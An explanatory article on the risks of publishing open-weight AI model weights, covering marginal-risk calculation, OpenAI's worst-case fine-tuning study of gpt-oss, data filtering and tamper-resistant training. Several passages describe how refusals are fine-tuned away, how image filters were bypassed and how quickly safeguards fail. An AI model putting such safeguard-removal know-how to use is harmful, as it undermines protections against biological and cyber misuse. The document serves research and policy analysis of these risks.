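# Novel risks of open-weight AI models and the evidence for restricting their distribution

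## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between a neural network's artificial neurons. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. Kimi K3, a large model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone with the weights, enough hardware and some freely available software can run the model without its training data or the developer's permission.

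The debate over publishing weights is mostly about foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Training one is expensive. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that computing for Meta's Llama 2 series cost around $6 million (3.3 million hours of graphics-processor time at $1.80 an hour). Adapting a finished model costs far less. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of new examples. This shifts the weights a little and changes how the model behaves.

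Most people who use AI never handle a model's weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests to the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API). Some developers sell fine-tuning the same way. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright in the AI supply chain, gives the example of OpenAI, which lets customers submit their own data to fine-tune the model underneath ChatGPT. The customer can then use the altered model, but OpenAI keeps the weights.

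### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable access, and fully open. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) gives examples of different levels: only Google DeepMind could use its Flamingo model, the public could use OpenAI's GPT-4 but only as a black box, and Meta let people download Llama 2.

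"Open-weight" covers the last two of Solaiman's levels. Kapoor and colleagues define a model as open if its weights are widely available, and call all other models closed. Under their definition, a model still counts as open even if its developer withholds the training data and code, excludes some users (by age, for instance) and forbids some uses. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, meets this definition. Anyone may download it, change it and sell products that contain it, subject to an acceptable use policy, as Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports. News coverage often calls such models "open source", although in ordinary software that term means that the human-readable code from which a program is built is available, and weights are not such code.

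A two-way split is useful because it marks where the developer's control ends, though it loses some detail because a developer can offer one model at several levels of access at once. Amazon, for example, also runs Ergo as a paid service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises an older proposal called structured access, in which people reach a model only through an interface where the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and withdraw the service. These controls depend on the developer holding the only copy of the model.

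### GPT-2, LLaMA and the move to China

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to release a language model in stages. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a family of four models, but published only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It published a 355-million-parameter model in May and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped the delay would give it time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and give society time to adapt. In its own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI gave "minimal evidence of misuse so far" as one reason for publishing the larger models. That finding is hard to interpret, because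 the fear may have been excessive or the early models may have been too weak to be worth misusing. If they were too weak, the lack of evidence revealed little about the risks of the largest model.

In early 2023 Meta restricted who could download the weights of its LLaMA models, rather than releasing them on a schedule. It offered them to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence. The weights leaked almost immediately, in March, and two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to complain about the release. Kapoor and colleagues treat the episode as proof that restrictions on who may download a model are hard to enforce. Any recipient can pass the file on, so a restricted download may become an open one.

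Meta then published Llama 2 openly and led the field for a while, until Chinese developers overtook it. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen replaced Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files, according to a Stanford analysis that The Decoder covered in *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Chinese models accounted for 41% of language-model downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%, according to Hugging Face figures relayed by DonanımHaber in *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi*. Downloads measure popularity more than strength, but the strongest open models have been Chinese too. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *China Focus* (2026) that the evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world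 when it was published, behind two closed American models. A newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beats Amazon's Ergo by 77.9 to 74.2 on a software-engineering test in Amazon's own launch announcement (2026), where the company had little reason to favor a rival. The Chinese lead is confined to open models. American models still had 81% of the app download market in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, relayed by UA.News in *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*.

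### Five things a developer gives up

Kapoor and colleagues name five properties that set open models apart: broader access, greater customizability, local use, no way to rescind access, and weak monitoring. Each takes some control away from the developer, which tends to be what users like about open models.

Publishing a model's weights reduces the developer's control over who can use it. A closed developer can choose its customers and refuse to serve a whole country. It can also let a government decide. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that in mid-2026 OpenAI agreed to let the US government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. An open developer can put conditions in a licence but has no good way to check that users follow them. Skill and hardware still limit who can use an open model, though the requirements vary enormously. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill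 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory, while many well-known image generators run on a phone. Broad access lets people who could never pay to train a model build on an existing one, and it lets companies compete to serve the same model. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing the weights would let other organizations host the model. Kapoor and colleagues doubt, however, that open models do much about concentration among chipmakers.

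The developer's safeguards are most vulnerable to customization. A closed developer decides which changes customers may make to a model and how they make them. A user who has the weights can compress the model, remove parts of it or fine-tune it on anything, including examples that train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Users can also bypass filters that sit outside the weights. When Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, users easily got around its filter against sexual imagery. Customers who can fine-tune a closed model through an API can sometimes weaken its refusals too, so the gap between open and closed models is narrower where a developer sells fine-tuning.

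The same freedom lets people make models that the original developer would not have made. A Singaporean team built Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), from People's Daily Online, a state outlet with an interest in the story. Building on another developer's model is common. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports a think tank's count of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026: 49.3% started from a Chinese model and 35.9% from an American one. Customizability also gives more people the power to decide what a model should and shouldn't say, which with a closed model belongs to one company. Some researchers need that power. Kapoor and colleagues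 cite a project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, whose output most closed models would have suppressed.

When a model's weights are published, users can run it on their own machines. A closed developer receives every prompt, because the computation happens on servers it runs or has arranged. Legal restrictions or caution often keep hospitals and banks from sending their records to an outside company, and with a downloaded model they don't have to. Open developers, however, generally don't have logs of what people ask and how they react, which closed companies learn from and which are commercially useful.

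Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off every foreign national from two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said the same day that it had to disable both models for all its customers to comply (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Meta could not do the same with Llama 2, an open-weight model. The developer of an open model can ask hosting sites to remove the file, which stops new downloads from those sites, but copies people have already downloaded still work, and their owners can share them directly.

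This permanence lets users rely on a model remaining available. Developers of closed models regularly retire old ones, so a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment may find the model gone. Businesses drew a similar lesson from the June shutdown, according to Dawn. Dawn also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the shutdown, so the rising price of closed models, which Dawn also mentions, probably explains more of the fall.

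Weak monitoring is the last of the five. A closed developer can check its traffic for signs of abuse and ban the accounts responsible. An open model may run on a laptop, rented cloud machines or a specialised hosting service, and the developer doesn't see the requests by default in any of these places. Hosting services know which models their customers run, and Kapoor and colleagues think developers could work with them on some kind of oversight, but a private machine has no such intermediary. The benefit is again privacy, since no company reads what the user types. How much safety is lost depends on how well closed models are monitored, which varies with the kind of misuse. For example, a request to find security flaws in code looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or the code's maintainer.

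Irreversibility seems to be the strongest reason for caution, because it makes a misjudgment about any of the other four changes permanent. But it also weakens the case for restricting later models of about the same strength, since withholding them prevents much less harm once a comparable model is permanently available.

### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about open weights tend to mix up whether AI is dangerous, whether publishing the weights makes it more dangerous, and whether a restriction would reduce the danger. Someone can answer yes to one of these questions and no to the next.

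Showing that an open model can do something harmful is evidence that AI can be dangerous, but not that openness adds to the danger, because a closed model or an ordinary web search might do just as well. In a small demonstration, Kapoor and colleagues showed code with a known security flaw to ChatGPT, which is closed, and Llama 2, which is open, and both spotted the problem. Llama 2 would therefore add danger only if OpenAI could stop a malicious user in ways that Meta could not. This added danger is called marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond some stated baseline, and Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step framework for assessing it. In late 2023 Stanford HAI called the evidence of marginal risk "quite limited", but that judgment concerned models far weaker than those of 2026, and a lack of evidence of risk does not show that a release is safe.

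Evidence that open weights add risk does not show that restricting them would reduce it. Sexual images made of people without their consent are the clearest example. Stanford HAI accepts that open models have contributed to this harm, but it rejects one proposed remedy, which is to license models that take a great deal of computing power to train. Image generators take far less, so the scheme would miss the models that cause the harm. If the US government forbade American companies to publish their strongest models, the ban would not bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, and people who already had Kimi K3 would keep it.

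## How the added risk of an open model is calculated

By January 2025, experts broadly agreed that the danger of publishing a model's weights should be judged by comparing each release with "existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies", according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that the UK government coordinated with contributors from 30 countries. They agreed less on how to make the comparison. Two analysts can calculate very different marginal risks for the same model if one compares it with a web search and the other with an open model published a month earlier.

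### Six steps from a threat to an estimate

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six-step framework from threat modelling, a computer security method for working out who might attack a system and how. Spear phishing, in which a scammer tailors an email to one victim, can illustrate the framework.

The analyst first identifies the threat, including what the misuse is, who would carry it out and how. A lone scammer and a state intelligence service have different resources and will use different methods. The second step is to describe the existing risk. For spear phishing, this means how much already happens without open models and how much damage it does. The third step is to describe existing defences, which for email include spam filters, protections built into operating systems and laws against fraud.

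The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk only in the fourth step. An open model that writes persuasive emails adds little risk if filters catch machine-written and human-written phishing equally well. It adds more if it makes a new kind of attack possible, or if the number of attacks overwhelms the people who deal with them. Kapoor and colleagues also allow a comparison with a hypothetical release of the same model through an API. That comparison requires checking how well the API's safeguards work, since users sometimes get around them.

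The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against any risk the model adds. Open models may help, for example as the basis for better disinformation detectors. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve, how cheap they will be to run and how quickly attackers will adapt.

### Seven studies, six of them incomplete

Kapoor and colleagues then applied these steps to earlier research. They chose seven kinds of misuse and one study of each that discussed openness. They judged six of the seven studies incomplete.

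The gaps were mostly in the comparison. Hazell (2023) described low-skilled scammers who use a language model to write their emails, but said little about how well email services and operating systems already stop such messages. Musser (2023) calculated how much a language model cuts a propagandist's writing costs, and considered the cost of evading the monitoring on a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues object that writing is probably the cheap part of a disinformation campaign, since the propagandist also has to maintain fake accounts and evade moderators. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), writing about voice-cloning scams, stated their assumptions clearly but barely compared open models with closed ones. Gopal and colleagues (2023) did not compare the information a model gives about dangerous pathogens with what is already on the internet. Lakatos (2023) did not consider Photoshop when discussing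 services that "undress" people in photographs, and Seger and colleagues (2023) named no particular attackers when discussing malware.

The exception was a study by Thiel and colleagues (2023) of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They estimated how common such images already were, reviewed the legal and technical defences, and explained why open weights make watermarks hard to enforce.

Kapoor and colleagues say only that these six studies do not, on their own, show that open models increase the risk to society. The studies may still be right, even though they are incomplete. They also do not show that open models are safe, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far does not show this either.

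The review sampled only seven studies, which the reviewers picked by hand, and a study could qualify without comparing open models to anything. Several of the reviewers worked for organizations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. This is less worrying because their method did not always favor openness. In their two worked examples, they found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws and a considerable one for sexual images of real people.

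### One release, three baselines

Kapoor and colleagues don't reduce their steps to a formula, but a simple one captures most of them:

added harm = number of actors × (success rate with the open model − success rate under the baseline) × harm per success × share not stopped by defences

The difference in the brackets is the uplift, or how much the model improves a person's chances of succeeding at a harmful task compared with the tools they had before. The last term covers only defences outside the model, such as a bank reversing a fraudulent payment. The model's own refusals already lower the success rate, so counting them again would understate the risk.

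The added risk is expressed as an absolute amount, in dollars or deaths per year, which is better than a percentage. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means many more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

In a hypothetical example, a developer is about to publish a model that is good at impersonating suppliers in emails to small firms. A thousand fraudsters each try the scam once a year, and with the new model 12% of them fool the victim into paying. The average payment is $50,000, and banks reverse 60% of the payments. Each percentage point of success therefore costs victims $200,000 a year.

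| Baseline | Success rate under the baseline | Uplift | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 4% | 8 points | $1.6 million |
| Best existing open model | 11% | 1 point | $200,000 |
| Closed model with imperfect safeguards | 8% | 4 points | $800,000 |

The closed model in the last row is as capable as the new one, but its safeguards block half of the fraudsters, who go back to web search and succeed 4% of the time. The other half get past the safeguards and succeed 12% of the time, so the overall success rate is 8%.

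The highest estimate is eight times the lowest, although the model is the same in every row. The last row also depends on the doubtful assumption that fraudsters turned away by the closed model would go back to web search when they could download a good open model instead. If they all used the existing open model, the success rate under the baseline would be 11.5%, and publishing the new model would add only $100,000 a year. A realistic baseline therefore includes everything else the person could use.

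The right baseline depends on the question. Web search is the right comparison for estimating how much harm language models have added in total. A developer deciding whether to cancel a release needs to consider what people would use instead, including existing open models. Comparing an open model with a closed one isolates the effect of openness, provided that the analyst is realistic about the alternatives.

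Developers measure added risk against different baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that thirteen AI organizations had published by October 2025. Amazon compared its models with publicly available research and existing tools such as internet search. Microsoft's comparison included "currently available open-weights models". Meta set the strictest condition, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, that condition could keep a very dangerous model below the threshold if another equally dangerous one existed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this variety with mature safety-critical industries, which mostly judge the likelihood and severity of harm against a stable baseline.

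Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for an existing model to cancel out the risk of an equally capable new one. Malicious users must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. The list was written for companies considering weakening their safeguards because a competitor's are weak, but it also applies to open releases. For example, Kimi K3 needs far more memory than a home computer has, so a new model with the same capabilities that ran on a laptop would make them available to many more people.

 

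The number of actors can also change. Suppose the invented fraud model is so easy to run that 200 people who would never have tried the scam take it up. At a 12% success rate, they alone would cost victims $480,000 a year, more than twice the added harm in the table's second row. Very large models have the opposite effect. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Their paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, was written by the safety organization Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.AI.

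The estimate is also less reliable when the baseline performs almost as well as the new model. If the fraud model's true success rate is between 9% and 15%, it adds $1 million to $2.2 million a year compared with web search, but between nothing and $800,000 compared with the best existing open model.

### When small increases add up

Almost any release looks minor compared with the one before it, but small increases in risk compound. If each release raises risk by 5% over the last, risk rises by about 63% after ten releases and about 165% after twenty.

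The same thing can happen in the fraud example, where the success rate is 4% with web search and 11% with the best existing open model. If seven earlier releases each raised the rate by one percentage point, each added $200,000 a year, for a total of $1.4 million. An analyst who compares the eighth release only with the seventh leaves out that $1.4 million.

The main objection to marginal risk is that small increases can add up over successive releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this objection more prominence than the 2025 edition's summary did, and warns that total risk can grow substantially "even if the marginal risk associated with each release appears acceptable". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects judging an open-weight release by comparison with the developer's previous one, on the grounds that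 risk could then grow exponentially.

One reply is to fix the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. A fixed baseline makes the accumulation visible, because the eighth fraud model then shows the full eight-point rise since web search.

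But with a fixed baseline, the newest model's added risk includes harm that would happen without it. Cancelling the eighth release would prevent $200,000 of fraud a year, not $1.6 million, because people would still have the seventh model on their computers. An analyst needs a fixed baseline to measure how much the harm has grown overall, and a current one to estimate how much harm stopping the next release would prevent.

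The accumulation objection is stronger against a lenient general rule than against a single release. A rule that allows every 5% increase also allows the cumulative 63% increase, so its designers should count the total. This only helps if the rule covers the developers responsible for most of the releases in the series, which is doubtful when they work in several countries.

Defences may also improve in the meantime. To cancel out a 63% rise in successful scams, the banks in the example would have to reverse about 75% of the payments instead of 60%. How realistic such an improvement is depends on the kind of harm. Banks can change their procedures every year, but a person whose intimate images have spread online can't get them back.

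A different problem arises when several models are each enough to cause the harm. Williams and colleagues compare it to someone who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would hold all five owners liable.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes the concept more bluntly, as a way for AI developers in general to justify unacceptable risks. One argument in the discussion is that, with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total. A reply gives the counterexample of three developers with independent risks of 80% each. Their total risk is 99.2%, and removing one lowers it only to 96%. The arithmetic is correct, but the example also shows that a developer's marginal risk can be low because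 disaster is almost certain with or without that developer.

### What the formula leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't determine whether a model should be released. It has no way to weigh the benefits of publication against the added risk, or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. The fraud model might help small firms recognize fake invoices. If it prevented $500,000 of fraud a year and caused $200,000, publishing it would be worthwhile on those figures alone, but the formula includes only the $200,000 of fraud it caused.

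The calculation also covers only known risks. A danger that nobody has thought of counts as zero, and the developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once someone discovers the danger. Because of this lack of later control, Tse and colleagues set more conservative thresholds for open models than for closed ones. That gives some protection against unforeseen dangers, but it doesn't establish how large the extra margin should be.

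Kapoor and colleagues deliberately exclude scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. Tse and colleagues also exclude them, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these scenarios worse than closed release does. Williams and colleagues would be less comfortable treating another risky model as harmless for this kind of risk. They point out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second could double that probability.

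An open release can also weaken the safeguards on closed models. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI could relax its requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy at the time contained a similar clause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises such clauses for tying safety standards to industry practice instead of to absolute levels of risk. The resulting harm would come from users of closed models, so an analyst who counts only the harm caused by users of the open model would miss it.

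### Caution about models that don't exist yet

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues for caution with the most capable models and considers other ways to pursue the goals of open source. Kapoor and colleagues criticize its treatment of cyberattacks. They say it describes attackers vaguely, doesn't describe how common malware attacks already are, gives no evidence that open models have contributed to any, and doesn't consider whether an attacker could get the same help from the internet or from a closed model with its safeguards bypassed.

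Some of this criticism is unfair when applied to future models. Nobody can produce incident reports for a model that doesn't exist, and by the time incidents occur, the weights are already public. But people worried about future models can still supply the missing facts about today's attackers, attacks and defences.

Researchers can then work backwards from a level of harm to the model ability that would cause it. Suppose a government considers an extra $1 million of fraud a year unacceptable. In the invented example, causing that much would take a model with a 16% success rate, five points above the best existing open model. Researchers can test new models for that level of ability before anyone publishes them. This would suit both camps fairly well. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a post by members of the Kapoor group, urges governments to be wary of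 curbing open models without evidence, but it also recommends investing in early-warning indicators of this general kind.

### A test for calling a risk novel

A novel risk is one that would be absent or materially smaller if the same model had stayed closed. To test for it, an analyst should name an actor and a harm, then estimate how often the actor would succeed with the published weights or any version that someone could make by fine-tuning them. The analyst should compare this with how often the same actor would succeed if the developer had kept the model closed. For the closed case, the analyst should assume that the model's safeguards work only as well as they do in practice and that the actor can still use web search, older software and existing open models.

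A risk is novel if publishing the weights adds a material amount of harm after allowing for likely defences, and if the analyst can trace that added harm to something open weights make possible, such as training away a model's refusals. The analyst should define "material" as an absolute amount of harm before anyone sees the result.

The invented fraud model fails this test while a nearly equal open model is available, because publishing it raises the success rate by only half a percentage point. If it were the first open model of its strength, with web search as the only fallback, publishing it would raise the success rate by four percentage points and cost victims $800,000 a year, which could well count as a novel risk. The analyst should still report the total added risk against a baseline from a stated date, because a series of models can each fail the test but together triple fraudsters'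 success rate compared with web search.

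## Testing a model as if its safeguards had been removed

Before publishing a model's weights, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests. But the refusals are stored in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them with further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that users sometimes weaken it by accident when they fine-tune a model on ordinary data.

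Removing refusals takes some skill, but only one person needs that skill, because that person can share the altered copy. A developer should therefore judge an open release by what the model can do after a capable adversary has modified it. This worst-case testing can give a very different result from testing the model as released. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, scored about 0% on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. A version that OpenAI had fine-tuned to comply and to be better at biology scored higher than experts, who scored about 20%.

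### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Those scores come from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI researchers tried, before releasing gpt-oss, to make it as dangerous as they could. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test.

The researchers imagined an adversary with expertise in machine learning, specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then played this role themselves, using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. They used OpenAI's own software, which was better than what most outsiders would have had.

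OpenAI's researchers trained one version of gpt-oss only to stop refusing requests. It refused almost no unsafe requests, and its scores on general tests held up. They trained another version for biology by having it practise searching the web, answering specialist questions and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. A third version practised hacking on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level in that area.

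OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines that level as "High" capability. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. The closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below High. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what a user could access after getting past its safeguards. The main open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

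| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Better | Worse | About the same |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80% | Worse | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
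| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Worse | Worse | Significantly better |

The model was good at answering questions in writing but worse at working out why an experiment had failed, even after training aimed at that weakness. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that o3 also did better on tacit knowledge. The study tested a near-final version of gpt-oss rather than the released version used for the card, which may explain why the results differ. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five percentage points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

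Training the model to hack achieved much less. Its improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and it still scored three points below o3. No model completed any of five longer exercises, which required breaking into a simulated network step by step without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon on promising approaches. They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to reach a 75% success rate. An attacker looking for flaws in downloaded code could perhaps make that many attempts, but doing so on someone else's live network would probably attract attention.

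OpenAI used these comparisons to make two arguments for releasing gpt-oss. Even after fine-tuning, the model was on average no more capable than o3, which was already below OpenAI's High capability threshold. Existing open models also came close to the fine-tuned version on most of the biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss would add little. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

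The second argument depended on a baseline that changed during the study. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1 as its main open-weight model for comparison. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through, and the company then relied on them to conclude that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. If OpenAI had finished before they came out, the same model would have looked like a larger advance.

The comparison was also uneven, which probably exaggerated the risk of gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the other open models, and it tested most of the others without web browsing. Their worst-case scores would presumably have been higher, narrowing gpt-oss's lead. But the study therefore did not measure the worst case for models that people could already download.

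### What the outside reviewers questioned

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its methods before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. OpenAI's count includes 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, although the table in METR's review adds up to 8.

The main unresolved complaint was about the threshold at which a model counts as High. METR (2025) asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment, and later that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose those thresholds or its reasons for them. Outsiders could therefore see that gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, but not how far o3 was below the High threshold.

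METR describes o3 as close to the threshold because it had beaten experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so the conclusion depended heavily on that test, and an early version had overestimated how well models did. OpenAI fixed the test and ran all the models again. It also received a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it was an imperfect measure of real laboratory troubleshooting, but OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. On TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced with the study, o3 also fell short of the experts, which made the conclusion less dependent on a single test.

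The review was narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It says it removed one reference at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

METR also points out a case the review did not cover. A biology company with more resources than the imagined adversary might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, making a more dangerous model without intending to.

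### Protection that survives modification

If fine-tuning can remove refusals, a more durable approach might be to stop the model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The researchers filtered in stages, so that only suspicious documents needed a slower check.

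The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been left out of their training. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (rounds of adjustments to the weights) on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. This was more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents.

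OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology-related datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a model can learn a lot about biology from half the usual data. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, and complain that developers often publish too few of them for a proper comparison.

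A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models could answer questions about biological threats effectively when given a text containing the answer. Many models can now search the web for such texts. A filtered model may be worse at finding and judging sources, as human novices are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

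Filtering training data seems to work better for removing a whole area of science than for removing a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. Computer security is especially difficult to filter because the same knowledge helps people attack and defend systems. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes research on models that learn from DNA and protein sequences, in which harmful knowledge could persist despite filtering and common techniques could recover it.

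Tamper-resistant training tries to make a finished model's safeguards harder to remove. Developers of these methods often report that a model withstands training on thousands of harmful examples or more. But Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack these defences, the best ones last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Ordinary safety training often fails within dozens of steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

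Even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues make the same point about *Deep Ignorance*, a significant concession because O'Brien and Casper are listed first and second on both papers. An attacker may find it harder to get suitable training data than to pay for the computing, but it isn't clear how much of an obstacle that is.

### Procedures proposed in 2026

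Because no safeguard reliably survives modification, a developer has to do most of its risk management before publishing the weights. The framework by Tse and colleagues starts by sorting the people who might misuse the model into four groups, from least to most capable: ordinary users, who rely on other people's tools; skilled developers, who can do some fine-tuning on one machine; professional teams, who can retrain the whole model; and actors with as much money, data and computing power as the model's developer. A test of what ordinary users could do should include any modified versions that the more capable groups might publish for them.

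*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes a more detailed profile of the adversary that covers technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. The developer would write the profile before testing the model, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. This would make it harder for the developer to choose a weaker adversary after seeing the results.

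A profile like this would have made the gpt-oss study easier to interpret. The High threshold for biology concerns help for novices, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of their training data. They treat their results as an upper limit on the help a novice might get. Separate profiles for the expert who modifies the model and the novice who uses it would have made that assumption explicit.

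Next, Tse and colleagues compare the model's worst case with existing tools and closed models. They recommend the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, and lighter checks for a model well below them. This could be too lenient when the best closed models are very dangerous, because an open model could trail far behind them and still be the most dangerous model anyone can download. The framework partly addresses this with "red lines", or fixed limits on danger. It suspends any release that crosses one, and recommends restricted or staged release for models in a middle zone.

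Developers should also repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tool use or form of release, so that they don't rely on old results for a new version. Retesting is less useful against changes that other people make after release, since a worrying result would come too late to withdraw the model.

Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before the company widened access and opened an API. According to the framework, Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

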